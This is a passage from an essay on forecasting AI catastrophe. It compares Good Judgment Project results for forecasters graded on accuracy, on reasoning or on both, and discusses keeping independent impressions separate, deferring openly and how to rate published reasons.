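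Half of the reasoning grade was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings by fellow forecasters outside the experiment. About 11 of them rated each written explanation without seeing the author's name or probability. Raters could also change their own forecasts after reading an explanation, so the project could measure how persuasive and how helpful the explanations were.

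| Graded on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

(These are Brier scores on the original scale, where always saying 50% earns 0.5.)

In the Good Judgment Project, individuals graded on accuracy forecast best. On the early questions they did about as well as individuals graded on their reasoning, but they pulled ahead on later ones. The researchers think the accuracy group was freer to experiment and learn from its mistakes, while the reasoning group stuck more closely to the guidelines. Earlier laboratory experiments had mostly found that grading people on their reasoning worked better, but most of these lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers.

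Feedback might also explain the gap. The accuracy group received scores about three times a month as questions resolved. The reasoning group learned the outcomes but didn't get a detailed breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended. The difference between individuals was also small, about 0.02.

A separate group whom nobody held accountable scored much worse, at 0.41. However, the project hadn't assigned people to this group at random. They had joined through news coverage and faced fewer entry requirements, so they may have been weaker forecasters to begin with.

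The experiment gives some support to the worry that scoring people discourages them from giving good reasons. Forecasters graded only on accuracy wrote explanations that changed fewer readers' minds, probably because they had less to gain from writing good ones. The reasoning group's advantage was more than eloquence, since readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85% of the time and improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. The reasoning group's own forecasts were less accurate, but its explanations helped more readers improve.

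It's hard to say how much of this applies to AI catastrophe. The accuracy group could learn from more than 130 questions in ten months, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about events in 2100. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse. AI catastrophe is a politically charged subject. Grading people on near-term AI questions may make them better at those, but there's little reason to expect the same improvement in their forecasts of catastrophe.

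### Keeping independent impressions separate

In the cascade model, the group does far better if people reveal their clues as well as their choices. Forecasters can similarly give two numbers, one for their independent impression and one for their view after hearing from others. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (TsviBT, 2025) recommends doing this and naming the source of any borrowed opinion so that listeners don't count it twice. For example, someone might say, "Every expert whose writing on AI makes sense to me thinks alignment is hard, but I haven't worked on it myself." Listeners then know that the speaker is contributing only a judgement about whose writing makes sense.

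Tournaments should score the forecasts people make after considering others' views, but not their independent impressions. Scoring the impressions would give forecasters a reason to mix in the consensus, and the impressions would no longer be independent.

Organisers can also collect forecasts before anyone sees the others'. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group may do better if early choices stay hidden for a while, and the XPT had participants forecast alone first. This is easy to do and prevents direct copying, but it doesn't remove the shared influence of having read the same authors for years.

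### Publishing reasons

Reasons help listeners see when ten forecasts all rely on one argument. They also let people look for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare forecast of 12%. But if people feel they must always give reasons, some will invent them. TsviBT suspects this happens when people object to genetic engineering mainly because others do. On this account, they find that awkward to admit, so they offer one objection after another and stay just as opposed when one fails. If forecasters did the same, their published reasons would make copied opinions look independent.

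TsviBT proposes making it respectable to say "I'm deferring to Carol on this" and expecting Carol to defend the view in a debate. People who defer can still say what would make them stop trusting her, such as evidence that her past arguments were often wrong. This focuses the checking on the few people whose reasoning many others rely on, where it is most useful. It works only if someone is willing to debate Carol and if the people who defer to her pay attention to the result.

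### Grading both

In the Good Judgment Project's experiment, the group graded on both accuracy and reasoning got most of the benefits of each. Its average forecast was 0.03 better than that of the group graded only on reasoning, out of a possible gain of 0.05. It also gained about 70% of the extra persuasiveness. The project only tried weighting accuracy and reasoning equally, so a different weighting might work better.

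Forecasts of catastrophe have no results to grade, so scores would depend almost entirely on the grade for reasoning. This makes the choice of raters much more important. The project's raters had taken the same course and would soon find out what had happened, whereas people who rate an argument about AI catastrophe may reward the conclusions they agree with. Hiding the author's name and probability would help, though raters could often guess both from the argument. A tournament could also ask sceptics and concerned experts to rate the same explanations, and publish the two sets of marks separately. Readers with only an hour could then start with the arguments that the other side rated highly, whoever wrote them.
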